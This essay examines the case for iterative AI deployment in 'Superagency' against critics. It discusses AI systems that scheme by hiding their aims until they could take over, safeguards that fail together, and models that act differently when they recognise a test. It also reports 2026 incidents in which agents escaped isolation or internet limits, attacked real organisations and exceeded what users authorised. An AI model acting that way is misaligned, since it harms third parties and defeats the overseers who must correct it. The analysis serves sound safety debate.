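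Hoffman and Beato's argument requires a connection between weak AI systems and strong ones, and the idea that models form a series provides it. A developer who has learned to stop one model from inventing facts has a head start with the next if the two are similar. But if a new model differs abruptly, the old lessons may not apply, and Mowshowitz thinks this has already happened several times.

Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and worked on the GPT-2 release, approved of most of the document but objected to its account of that release soon after it was published. He pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in increments and shared what it learned at each one, so the release was an early case of iterative deployment and had never depended on the idea that AGI would come in one jump. He also worried that the new account put the burden of proof on people who urged caution,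 requiring them to show overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before a company would hold a model back.

The dates support Brundage. OpenAI kept the largest GPT-2 model back for nine months while it watched what people did with the smaller ones, which closely matches the method it later named iterative deployment. Mowshowitz makes a similar correction. He recalls that critics in 2019 demanded the full model at once, when nobody understood what its effects might be, and he thinks the worries look silly only in hindsight. He also says iterative deployment is meant to test such worries while the developer can still turn the model off. GPT-2 is an imperfect example of that, because OpenAI published the parameters of every version and could not recall a model once it was released.

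If Brundage is right, iterative deployment has included holding models back from the beginning, and OpenAI did this without a law or treaty requiring it. The method is then compatible with a good deal of caution, and "release it and learn" is an incomplete description of what OpenAI did in 2019.

### When the argument holds

Whether public use works as a safety method depends first on whether people can see the AI's failures. A user who misses a train after asking a chatbot for the departure time knows that the answer was wrong. But if a chatbot advises women to ask for lower salaries than men with the same experience, each user sees only her own answer, which may look reasonable, and a hundred million conversations could pass without a complaint. Finding the bias requires comparing answers across users, which usually only the company or a researcher with access to its records can do.

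The damage from each failure also has to be limited. Finding a fault is worth ten bad recipes but not ten successful attacks on a power grid, and the formula gives only the number of failures, not their severity. Hoffman accepts this limit, since he wants firm measures against the most dangerous uses and only monitoring and discussion for most of the rest. His case for learning from mass use therefore covers only harms below some threshold of severity. Ball reports that David Sacks, who generally opposes regulation and was until recently the White House official in charge of AI, came to a similar view about Mythos, an Anthropic model with extraordinary hacking abilities. Sacks thought such models could not be released to the public as soon as they were ready.

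Users' reports help only if they reach someone who can act on them. The wrong-dose example used an assumed rate of one complaint for every twenty victims, but nobody knows the true rate for most faults, and it is probably lowest where users like the result. A student whose chatbot flatters her essays has little reason to report the flattery. A criminal who finds a way around a model's safeguards has a reason to keep quiet, because he will want the method to keep working.

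Finally, developers have to correct faults faster than they introduce new ones. Suppose a company needs four months to collect reports, trace a fault to its cause and retrain the model to remove it. If it releases a new model every six months, it can fix the fault before the next release. If it releases one every two months, it will have released two more models by the time the first fix is ready, and each may have faults of its own. Amodei's wish for another year or two to study existing models is in effect a wish to restore this condition.

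Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for the models of early 2025, with proper precautions, but he adds a requirement that Hoffman and Beato's introduction leaves vague. He thinks the method works "if and only if" developers use it partly to find out when to stop. If a company learns about its products from every release but always concludes that it should make another, it has learned nothing about its release policy. He also thinks that a developer can experiment much more boldly with a model that stays on the developer's own computers, because the developer has better options when something goes wrong.

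### Hoffman on pauses and restricted release in 2026

Hoffman's early statements in 2026 were close to the book's argument. In April, Semafor's *Reid Hoffman says AI is going to be blamed* (2026) reported his warning that a country with a sceptical public could become the Poland of the new industrial revolution rather than the England. He complained that people blamed AI for everything, including rising electricity prices, which he said had no correlation with data centres.

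In June, Hoffman responded to a US government export control order that cut off all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX is 'not an AI company'*, writes that the order was prompted by a warning from Amazon's chief executive about a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards, which Anthropic was already trying to fix. Hoffman, who has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, called the government's approach "autocratic willy-nilly". He objected that it followed no stated principle or predictable rule, and that it punished one company and spared its rival. He acknowledged that there might be a legitimate cybersecurity reason for it. He wanted restrictions to follow clear rules, which is a milder position than opposing any restriction on models.

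A month later, Hoffman was more worried. He introduced a July 22 post on cyber warfare by writing that "AI helps attackers first and defenders second", and added that the dangerous years between the two had already begun. This is hard to reconcile with the hope that people adapt safely by using the technology, at least where attackers are among the quickest to learn. Defenders may eventually catch up, but who gets hurt before then depends on who adapts first.

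Hoffman (2026) made his fullest statement on slowing down in *AI for All Americans*, which came out on September 16, four days after Amodei's essay. He wrote that the existential risk from AI is genuine, applauded Amodei's proposals, and welcomed Altman's agreement. But he saw no plan to bring the benefits to ordinary Americans. He argued that if companies and governments can negotiate the conditions under which AI may advance, they can also negotiate how its progress will improve people's lives.

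This is a change from the book, whose introduction lists pauses and prohibitions among the attempts to stop history that it says will not help people meet the challenges of AI. In September Hoffman also described "speed is safety" as the argument of extreme accelerationists. He criticised them for denying that data centres raise electricity bills, though he had made a similar denial in April. The public had been complaining about those bills all along, so he moved towards the public's view on this question.

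Slower development suits his argument for mass use better than the book's opposition to pauses did, because it gives developers more time to fix the problems users find. He still rejects an absolute moratorium. He wrote that it would require an unrealistic degree of global cooperation, and that if well-intentioned developers stopped, power over the technology would pass to less accountable ones and to hostile nations such as China.

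## The safety critics' objection: some failures come too late to learn from

Learning from failure works only if people survive the failure and can still correct its cause. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, think that a superintelligence that turned against people would leave nobody to correct it. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, appeared in September 2025, eight months after *Superagency*. Its main thesis, according to LessWrong's *IABIED* (2025), is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods anything like today's, everyone on Earth will die.

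AI safety researchers do not seem to have reviewed *Superagency*. Their objections apply to its method, iterative deployment, but not to much of the rest of the book, including the hopes it expresses for medicine and teaching.

According to Transformer's *Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Soares would have an international authority monitor every cluster of more than eight of 2024's best AI chips, make it illegal to publish research into more powerful AI techniques, and have states enforce the treaties by threatening to bomb data centres. Hoffman and Beato think no such worldwide agreement is feasible. But a reader can reject these proposals and still accept the argument about irreversible failure.

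### A test that nobody can repeat

On the book's website, in *Resources for Chapter 10*, Yudkowsky and Soares define alignment as reliably getting useful work out of a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. They divide the history of AI at the point where a system becomes able to kill everyone if it tries. Before that point, developers can watch a system go wrong, work out why and try again. After that point, the system must never try, because it would succeed.

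In an online supplement, reproduced in the comments on an alignment researcher's 2025 essay, *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers have to align the system Before, and that the alignment has to hold After, in conditions they could never safely test. Engineers occasionally manage something similar with space probes, some of which work the first time even though nobody can repair them after launch. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute those successes to robust tools and strong predictive theories, and they think AI research has neither. Training a modern AI system produces billions of numbers, and nobody can read the system's aims from them.

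A good record is also weak evidence of safety when disasters are rare and irreversible. If each new release carries a 2 per cent chance of an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one in twenty releases is about 33 per cent. The developer can't estimate the risk per release from experience, because twenty releases without a disaster show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the risk is below about 14 per cent per release. The rate of a rare wrong dose becomes easier to measure as more patients report it, but the first irreversible disaster ends the observations. This calculation treats all releases as equally risky. If the risk rises with each stronger model, the past record is even weaker evidence about the next release.

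Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the one below, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top. The analogy challenges Hoffman's trust in commercial pressure. Customers punish a company whose chatbot invents court cases, but on the ladder the market rewards every step in the same way until the one that kills everyone.

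### A system with a reason to wait

The gap between Before and After would matter less if a system's behaviour while weak were a good guide to its behaviour when strong. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone considering a co-worker, Bob, as dictator of a country. Making Bob mock dictator of a town would be a poor test, because the townspeople are watching and can still deny him the job, so an honest Bob and a patient, dishonest Bob would both govern well.

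Researchers call an AI system "scheming" if it hides its aims from its developers. Training might produce a system that pursues an unintended aim and predicts that its developers will retrain it if it misbehaves openly. Such a system would have a reason to behave well for the moment, even if it were neither malicious nor conscious.

A contributor to the discussion of *A non-review* described how this would affect research. If schemers can hide reliably at a level of ability well below the one needed to seize control, researchers can catch and study only the schemers too weak to hide reliably, but their methods have to work on systems all the way up to the level that could seize control. The schemers they catch may also be a misleading sample, since they differ from the ones that escape detection.

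Mass use does not help with this problem, because even a hundred million users can report only what a system has done, not what it would do if it had the chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether developers could instead read the system's internal states, or simulate a situation in which it could take over and see what it does. Both approaches depend on a theory of how the system thinks, and nobody can check that theory under the real conditions. If the system designs its own successors, their internal workings may also differ from its own.

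A misaligned system might not wait, though. If it gave itself a 10 per cent chance of success but expected its developers to replace it soon with something stronger, it might try anyway. It would probably fail visibly, which would give people a warning. Yudkowsky and Soares think a warning may come but that nobody should count on one.

### Safeguards that fail together

Mowshowitz makes a less extreme objection in his reply to OpenAI's 2025 account of its method. He worries about "phase changes," points at which the precautions that worked on earlier models stop working or no longer match the dangers. He counts GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1 and the research tool Deep Research as plausible past examples, and expects the most important ones are still to come. He also thinks AI systems will probably become more dangerous just as the safeguards stop working, because greater ability is a main reason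 safeguards fail.

OpenAI uses several safeguards because any one of them can fail. If training fails to make a model safe, testing may still reveal the problem, filters may block a harmful answer, monitoring may spot misuse, and investigators may close the account responsible. Suppose each of these five measures fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all five fail once in 100,000 times. Mowshowitz objects that they are not independent, because a model that can get past one safeguard will often be able to get past the others. He thinks that in a crisis the four additional layers provide about one extra chance to prevent failure. With the same failure rate, the risk of total failure would then be about one in 100, a thousand times the first estimate.

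He also worries that, because AI abilities are growing exponentially, a company that waits for visible harm before it acts will act too late. If a danger doubles every four months and a company takes a year to respond, the danger will be eight times as large when the response arrives. Hoffman and Beato want rules to follow experience, but on these assumptions that experience would always be out of date.

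Releases can also shorten the time they are meant to provide. Mowshowitz thinks ChatGPT's release mattered mainly because it set off a surge in AI use and spending, brought OpenAI money and attention, and helped turn it into a product company. OpenAI learned from ChatGPT's users, but it and its rivals also built the next models sooner. He considers the current safety benefit of iterative deployment a coincidence, because he thinks companies use it mainly because it is good business and would have the same commercial reason to continue if it became dangerous.

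His last objection is that people could gradually lose control of the economy without a sudden disaster or a misaligned system. They may hand decisions to AI because it does each job more efficiently, and competitors who keep a human in charge will lose ground. For example, a bank might let a program approve its loans, then set its lending policy, then choose its managers, and be more profitable at every step. Customers would have no fault to report. If such changes spread through the economy, people could lose control without any single failure to learn from.

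### The case for many chances

*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* gives the most direct reply. It praises Yudkowsky and Soares for their honesty and agrees that AI could cause catastrophes, but rejects what it calls their "binary" picture of AI as either weak or superintelligent. AI abilities have grown quickly but continuously so far, and different skills pass the human level at different times, so people should expect increasingly large accidents before they face a system that could kill everyone. They will also have better AI to defend themselves and study the next system.

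On this view, many successive Bobs come between the mock mayor and the dictator. They do an intern's work, then a junior employee's, then a manager's, and perhaps later run a real town and a province. For the takeover to come as a surprise, every Bob would have to hide its intentions perfectly while making mistakes at other tasks. The essay's defenders in the discussion found this very unlikely. They thought it more likely that humanity would have "many shots" and miss them all because people had explained away the early failures.

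Yudkowsky and Soares's supporters replied that even if progress is continuous, some failures could still kill the people who would have learned from them. They argued that gradual change can have abrupt effects, as when a slowly rising river tops a levee. A system's ability to plan could improve a little each month, and its behaviour could still change sharply in the month when a takeover became a realistic plan. The essay's defenders answered that there would be no such month, because abilities in hacking, biology and planning would develop at different speeds, and a tendency to deceive would appear in small matters first.

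Both sides accept that developers learn something from weak systems, but they disagree about how much of it applies to more capable ones. The essay's defenders see a long series of problems, each only slightly harder than the last, and expect a method that worked on the earlier ones to work on the next or fail visibly. Their opponents think that preventing a capable system from taking power is a separate problem that nobody can practise on. The defenders accept that if AI became deeply embedded in infrastructure and every model turned malicious at once, the result could be human extinction, but they dispute that this would happen without warning.

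Collier argues that Yudkowsky and Soares need a fast takeoff, a sharp jump from subhuman to superhuman AI, to support their claim that people get only one attempt. She found that they give it two sentences in their introduction and hardly defend it. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the abilities of a village idiot and Einstein, and she points out that it has spent years there. Yudkowsky told her that his argument does not depend on a fast takeoff. He is right that a takeover would be irreversible however slowly AI gained the ability to attempt one. But gradual progress would give people more time to catch a system trying, so Collier's objection still weakens the case for the book's certainty. Collier doesn't claim that present safety techniques are enough, and agrees that those that worked on a small chatbot in 2023 may fail on later systems. A review in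 Lawfare also calls the thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

### What Google DeepMind means by continuity

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), explicitly assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that the general abilities of AI will increase fairly smoothly and predictably as developers add computing power, research effort and data. If this holds, testing a safety method on the current model gives some evidence of how it will work on the next one, and developers need to prepare only for abilities that could plausibly appear soon.

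The assumption allows for sudden improvements, provided that no single jump takes a model from hopeless to reliable at a task, the jumps are rare enough for a company to deal with each one, and each is confined to a narrow skill. Dangerous projects usually require several skills, so a model that suddenly became excellent at chemistry might still be too poor at planning to carry out an attack.

Shah and colleagues cite research in which forecasters predicted models' scores on broad tests to within 20 percentage points when training computation rose tenfold. Large jumps do happen on single tasks, but the researchers found few in which a model went from guessing to more than 90 per cent correct. One of these, GPT-3's jump on a set of mathematical word problems, came with a more than tenfold increase in training computation. This is decent evidence that general ability grows smoothly, but weaker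 evidence about safety, because 20 points could separate a model that usually fails at a dangerous task from one that often succeeds. The research also concerns what models can do, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares worry mainly about what a model would choose to do with a new ability.

Under the plan, if a company overlooks something its model can do, its users are likely to find it, and the company can then make better forecasts. This supports Hoffman and Beato's case well, and it comes from researchers who take extinction seriously. But Shah and colleagues also write that developers cannot wait to see severe harms before deciding how to prevent them, so they want companies to prevent the worst uses of a model's abilities beforehand.

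The assumption could fail in several ways. Researchers might discover a fundamentally different way to build AI, or a training technique that is much better than the old ones from the start. Models might cross a threshold of coherent reasoning that improves many skills at once, though Shah and colleagues consider this unlikely. An outsider might also find a trick that makes an existing model much more capable, suddenly giving everyone with access to that model abilities that nobody has tested for safety. With mass use, someone would find such a trick sooner, and more people could use it at once.

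Continuity, as DeepMind defines it, also says nothing about the calendar. Shah and colleagues think AI may come to automate AI research, and they use a standard economic model to examine what would follow. In the model, A is the efficiency of AI software, λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, better software amounts to more researchers, and the growth rate of A is proportional to

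A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up the next. Suppose that λ − β is 0.5 and that efficiency first takes twelve months to double. The next four doublings take about 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months. By the last one, a company that needs four months to trace and repair a fault cannot finish before efficiency doubles again. The evidence on whether λ exceeds β is mixed. The best data, from computer chess, put the ratio of λ to β at 0.83, which implies that progress would slow down. Estimates for several other fields were above 1, but not by a statistically significant amount.

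In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, Daniel Filan asked Albanie, who co-wrote the plan, how people could keep testing and repairing systems if the milestones arrived every three days, and then every day and a half. Albanie replied that AI would have to do much of the safety work, and that if the developers could not become confident enough in the result, progress would have to stop. His answer shows that continuity by itself does not justify Hoffman and Beato's method. Ordinary users need weeks or months to notice a fault, complain about it and change their habits, so public learning also requires progress to be gradual in calendar time.

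### The failures of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face that alarmed Altman and Amodei ran from July 11 to 13, 2026, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI found only on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated independently and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

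Anthropic had similar failures. The Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes Anthropic's July 30 disclosure that three of its models had broken into three real organisations. Anthropic had set up the tests incorrectly, and some dated back to April.

Both companies then paused some of their work. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28 and had suspended for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

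On September 20, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and paused other work in which its most capable models use tools. Reuters then reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what its users had authorised.

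These events are close to what the essay's defenders had forecast a year earlier. The failures were visible and serious, people survived them, and companies stopped work to study the causes. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra also meets Mowshowitz's demand that developers use what they learn to decide when to stop. Outsiders can sometimes measure a dangerous tendency before it causes harm. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, though nobody had asked it to. The figure for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 per cent.

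Yudkowsky and Soares can point to the same events. The tendency was more than four times as common in the stronger model, although OpenAI had the chance to learn from the weaker one. Another agent escaped its limits about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, so the summer's corrections were incomplete. OpenAI also took days to trace an attack by hundreds of agents that had not tried especially hard to hide. None of those agents could have defeated everyone who tried to stop them, so all of this happened Before. These events are evidence that companies can respond to failures they survive, but they cannot settle how a system would behave if it could win.

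The agents broke into other companies during testing and training, before the public could use the models, so the developers, the victims and the outside investigators learned about these faults without any contribution from mass use. Iterative deployment as OpenAI practises it does include testing before release, but Hoffman and Beato's argument for having hundreds of millions of users find the faults then does not apply to the most dangerous ones. Hugging Face also suffered the consequences of a test it had not agreed to join, so keeping a model from the public does not by itself keep the public safe from it.

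### Models that recognise a test

Testing before release has its own weakness, because models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources and asked which came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, while a simple human baseline scored 0.92. The models did better on transcripts of an AI carrying out a task than on ordinary conversations.

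Test results can mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that this happens. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained two models to avoid covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. For one of them, OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be taking a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. The researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the test.

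A model that misbehaves in one real task out of 100, but recognises 80 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those, will misbehave in only one test out of 500. Testers would then underestimate its rate of misbehaviour by a factor of five. If it recognised every test, it would pass them all, as Yudkowsky and Soares's mock dictator would have.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. METR concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face attack seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. They apparently broke into a real company partly because they treated the situation as a test. Better disguised tests would probably not fix this, since a model that pursues a high score can do damage in any task it expects to be marked on.

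Hoffman and Beato can argue better from these findings than from the incidents. If models behave differently in tests, developers also have to watch them in real use, and a model is less likely to treat millions of ordinary tasks as a test than a few thousand staged ones. A company could release a model to a limited group, compare its behaviour there with its test results, and treat a large difference as a warning. This would work for faults that appear in everyday tasks, such as a programming assistant hiding its mistakes. It would work much less well for the behaviour that most worries Yudkowsky and Soares, because ordinary requests, such as asking for a recipe, do not give a model a chance to seize power.

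## The ethics critics' objection: the public carries the risk and companies keep control

Yudkowsky and Soares fear a failure that nobody survives to correct. Other critics would object to mass use even if developers corrected every failure in time. They argue that the public suffers the harm from each fault until developers fix it, while a few companies keep the profits and make the decisions. Some add that using AI can weaken the abilities that Hoffman and Beato expect it to strengthen. Most of these critics write about technology companies in general, and few seem to have reviewed *Superagency*.

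### How reviewers received the book

Much of the praise came from the technology industry. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed *Superagency* and credited Hoffman, who sits on Microsoft's board, with working "toward equitable opportunities". *Reid Hoffman's Superagency*, a post on the investor Brad Feld's blog, called the book "spectacular" and recommended it to every non-technologist. Intelligence Squared, which organises public debates, quotes brief praise from Bill Gates, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Harari's praise is the most surprising because he often warns about AI, though he could find the book "fascinating and insightful" and still disagree with it.

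David Shaywitz (2025) accepted the book's view of history in *Bidding Farewell To Dystopia*, his review for *The Wall Street Journal*. His examples included the power loom, the telephone and the car. People feared that the telephone would damage friendships and that cars would tempt men to squander money they should have saved for a family. The power loom should trouble an optimist, though, because it ruined the handloom weavers, as they had feared, while other people bought cheaper cloth.

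The Kirkus reviewer of *Superagency* objected mainly to the book's comparisons. Hoffman and Beato argue that regulation cannot remove all risk, just as laws against robbery cannot guarantee that nobody will mug you. The reviewer replied that robbery and language models carry very different risks, and complained of hasty generalisations and false dichotomies. The reviewer also suspected that Beato's "endless conversations" with chatbots while drafting the book had reinforced the authors' bias. That is a guess, but the criticism of the comparisons does not depend on it.

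*Is AI expanding human agency or outsourcing it?*, a People Matters review for human resources managers, offered more substantial criticism. The reviewer admired how Hoffman and Beato place AI in the history of invention, but complained that they avoid any real discussion of social media's recent record, including loneliness, screen addiction and platforms that manipulate users for profit.

Social media is probably the closest precedent for what Hoffman and Beato propose. Companies gave billions of people a free product, recorded how they used it and constantly changed it in response. Learning from users makes a product safer only if the company is trying to learn about safety, and much of what these companies learned was how to hold people's attention.

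Hoffman told the Council on Foreign Relations that social networks, cable news and talk radio should work as a "collective learning system" that moves people towards the truth, and he proposed testing them on how they handle false claims about vaccines. He did not explain why platforms with two decades of user feedback might still fail that test.

Joachim Kehr, who edits a journal on space operations, called *Superagency* a passionate plea in an October 2025 review. He thought superagency could become global only if the world agreed to seize the opportunity together, and he doubted that it would. His doubt is awkward for Hoffman and Beato, who say that countries cannot agree to stop AI, because an agreement to share the gains might be just as hard to reach.

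The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con*, devoted a podcast episode to ridiculing *Superagency*. Their episode notes on Audible (2025) call it an "opus of magical thinking". The notes also list a study of participatory democracy in Porto Alegre, a Brazilian city whose residents helped decide how the local government spent its money. Hoffman and Beato think people help shape AI by using it. Porto Alegre's residents had a stronger kind of participation, because they could decide what the city built, not just whether to use it.

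### Consent to an unfinished product

Researchers who want to test something on people usually need their permission. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on people who solved fractions with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5. An ethics board at the University of California, Los Angeles, approved the experiments first. The participants gave informed consent, received about $15 an hour and could leave at any time without penalty. A schoolchild who does fractions at home with the same model gets none of these protections.

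Companies have angered people by ignoring the difference between research and ordinary business. The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, in *The Law of Informational Capitalism*, cites the outcry in 2014 when users learned that Facebook had altered their news feeds to study their emotions. Releasing a chatbot is different because the company is mainly providing a service. But Hoffman and Beato defend early release partly because it reveals what goes wrong, so by their own argument users are test subjects as well as customers.

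Hoffman and Beato can reply that people choose to use a chatbot and can stop at any time. Users also benefit immediately, whereas a volunteer in a drug trial may receive a placebo. Withholding the product also harms people who did not consent to the delay. This is a good reply for an adult who asks a chatbot for a recipe.

The argument that users consent to the risk is less convincing when they have little freedom to refuse. Hoffman told the Council on Foreign Relations in January 2025 that, by the end of that year, a software engineer who did not use several AI assistants might be "under-tooled". An engineer who takes up AI to keep her job has chosen it only in a weak sense. Informed consent also requires some knowledge of the risks, but the argument for mass use starts from the claim that nobody can know them all beforehand. People Matters also raises the problem of children, citing the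 case against OpenAI over the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had talked with ChatGPT.

Some of the people at risk never used the product. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Alessandro Bonatti, in an abstract that The Living Library reproduces, point out that data from one person reveals things about similar people. A man who tells a chatbot about his inherited heart condition has disclosed something about his sister. A user's conversation can also harm someone else directly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. When a conversation risked distorting a user's beliefs, those beliefs were most often about what someone else was thinking or feeling. If Claude tells a woman that her boyfriend is a narcissist, he may lose the relationship even though he never accepted Anthropic's terms.

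No technology gets the consent of everyone it affects, and requiring that would have blocked the telephone. Democracies usually deal with this by letting governments decide which risks people may impose on one another. But according to the Kirkus review of *Superagency*, Hoffman and Beato try to persuade readers that regulating industry is undemocratic. If they are right, people who do not use AI lose the most obvious way to influence how it affects them.

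### Who gains and who decides

Marc Rotenberg based his question to Hoffman on *Power and Progress*, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. Rotenberg told the Council on Foreign Relations that, according to Acemoglu, innovation does not naturally tend to benefit people broadly. Since the windmill, Acemoglu argues, it has usually concentrated wealth unless political institutions protected the public. A medieval lord who owned the local mill could require peasants to grind their grain there for a fee, so a better mill might make him richer without making their bread cheaper.

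Hoffman's example of a product that serves rich and poor alike was the iPhone, since Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, uses the same model as the Uber driver waiting outside. The example shows that companies have a reason to sell good products to nearly everyone, but not that the buyers share the profits or the decisions. The driver has much less power over the device than Cook does. He uses it to accept jobs at fares that Uber sets, through an app that Apple can remove from its store.

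The personal computer also became a mass product, but most people's incomes did not keep up with the economy. In his review of *Superagency*, Kehr notes that US output per person has almost doubled since 1980, while median household income has lagged far behind. He credits the point to Hoffman, but the words appear to be the writer Ted Chiang's. The anonymous site Prometheus Root reports that the book quotes Chiang and cites nobody else on inequality. Chiang concluded that the wealth from computers and the internet went mostly to a tiny minority. The timing alone doesn't prove this, because trade, taxes and the decline of unions also affected incomes. Still, the gains from growth were shared unequally even as computers reached nearly every home.

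Hoffman accepts that AI's gains should be widely shared. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he knew of no good theory of how to build AI except through companies, which he thinks are better than public institutions at taking risks and moving fast. He proposed auditors whose findings would be visible to government but perhaps not to the public. These auditors could catch a company breaking its promises, but they would not give the public a share of the profits or a say in what gets built.

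Hoffman and Beato also argue that strict rules would make concentration worse because, according to Shortform's summary of *Superagency*, large corporations can afford to comply while small companies, academics and public interest groups cannot. This is a real danger, but Hoffman's own remarks suggest that few organisations could lead the field even without such rules. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that companies with the most computing power have "massive advantages", and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had almost certainly relied on access to larger models to build its cheaper one.

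### The private commons

Income statistics leave out most of what people receive from free services, which Hoffman and Beato address with their idea of the private commons. Arango's summary of *Superagency* describes such services as a kind of public infrastructure in private hands, whose users receive something valuable and give up some privacy in return. For example, a nurse who posts her career history on LinkedIn pays nothing and may hear from hospitals she would never have thought to approach. LinkedIn gets her data and attention, and her profile makes the site more useful to the recruiters who pay for it. Similarly, a chatbot's user receives free answers, and the company can learn from the questions.

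Neither the nurse nor the chatbot's user controls the terms. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, and found that commons that last generally let their users help change the rules. In a private commons, only the owner can change the rules, and it can raise the price, add advertising or withdraw a model that people rely on. A government can also cut off access, as the United States did in June 2026 for foreign users of two Anthropic models.

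Users still have some influence because they can leave. Changing chatbots is fairly easy, since one works just as well if your friends use another. LinkedIn is harder to leave because its value to each user depends on the other people there. This is a problem for the idea of superagency, in which each person benefits from everyone else's use. The more people benefit from being on the same service, the more they lose by leaving, and the more freely its owner can change the terms.

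*The Platform Property Paradox* (2026), an article in the *Stanford Technology Law Review*, describes how companies profit from their users' participation. The value of a digital network grows rapidly as more people join, but the law gives Amazon, Google and Facebook rights similar to property rights. These rights let the companies exclude others from their networks and so keep much of the value that their users created.

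AI may extend the big platforms' advantage. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) argues that their unparalleled access to users and user data gives them an edge in developing AI agents. It adds that OpenAI and xAI now want to become platforms. Broad access could therefore strengthen a few companies even while it helps their customers, because the companies with the most users would collect the most data for improving their next products.

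The economist Mariana Mazzucato (2019) proposed a different kind of commons. She called for experiments with other forms of ownership, using the example of the data people produce in Google Maps or the travel app Citymapper. She also thought governments could use their own platforms to improve public services. A city that owned its residents' travel data could use it to plan bus routes. Private ownership also has advantages, since a city government might run a worse app or misuse the data. Mazzucato acknowledged that early fears of official misuse were one reason private companies built so much of the current system.

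Control over data also determines who learns from mass use. Hoffman and Beato want society to discover AI's faults together, but the companies keep most of the evidence. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that data on real use "is concentrated in a handful of labs". That spring it let research groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR run their own studies of about 250,000 Claude conversations. Anthropic believes no AI company had publicly done this before. The groups chose their questions and could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic, but they saw only summaries of the conversations.

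However, Anthropic chose the researchers and altered or removed a few results that described ways around its safeguards. Both restrictions have sensible reasons, and the arrangement is a good start, but outsiders still need the company's permission to check what its product does to people.

### Learning and persistence without AI

KQED's *In “SuperAgency,” Reid Hoffman Argues AI Will Empower, not Diminish, Us* quotes Hoffman and Beato as writing that AI gives people "superpowers of cognitive mobility", as the car gave them physical mobility. The People Matters reviewer found it paradoxical that many people already let AI do their thinking, though Hoffman and Beato admit that current AI lacks common sense and experience of the world. The reviewer asked whether such people have gained agency or handed it over to save time.

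Schools provide some of the best evidence. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment with roughly 1,000 secondary school students. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), students who could use GPT-4 freely did 48 per cent better in maths practice than students without it, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without AI. Liu and colleagues note that a version of GPT-4 that acted more like a tutor reduced the harm.

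*Faster Completion, Less Learning* adds to the experimental evidence by analysing millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over nearly three years. It concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they gained. Researchers did not assign the students to use AI, so other changes in their lives could explain part of the result, though the study's scale and length partly make up for this weakness.

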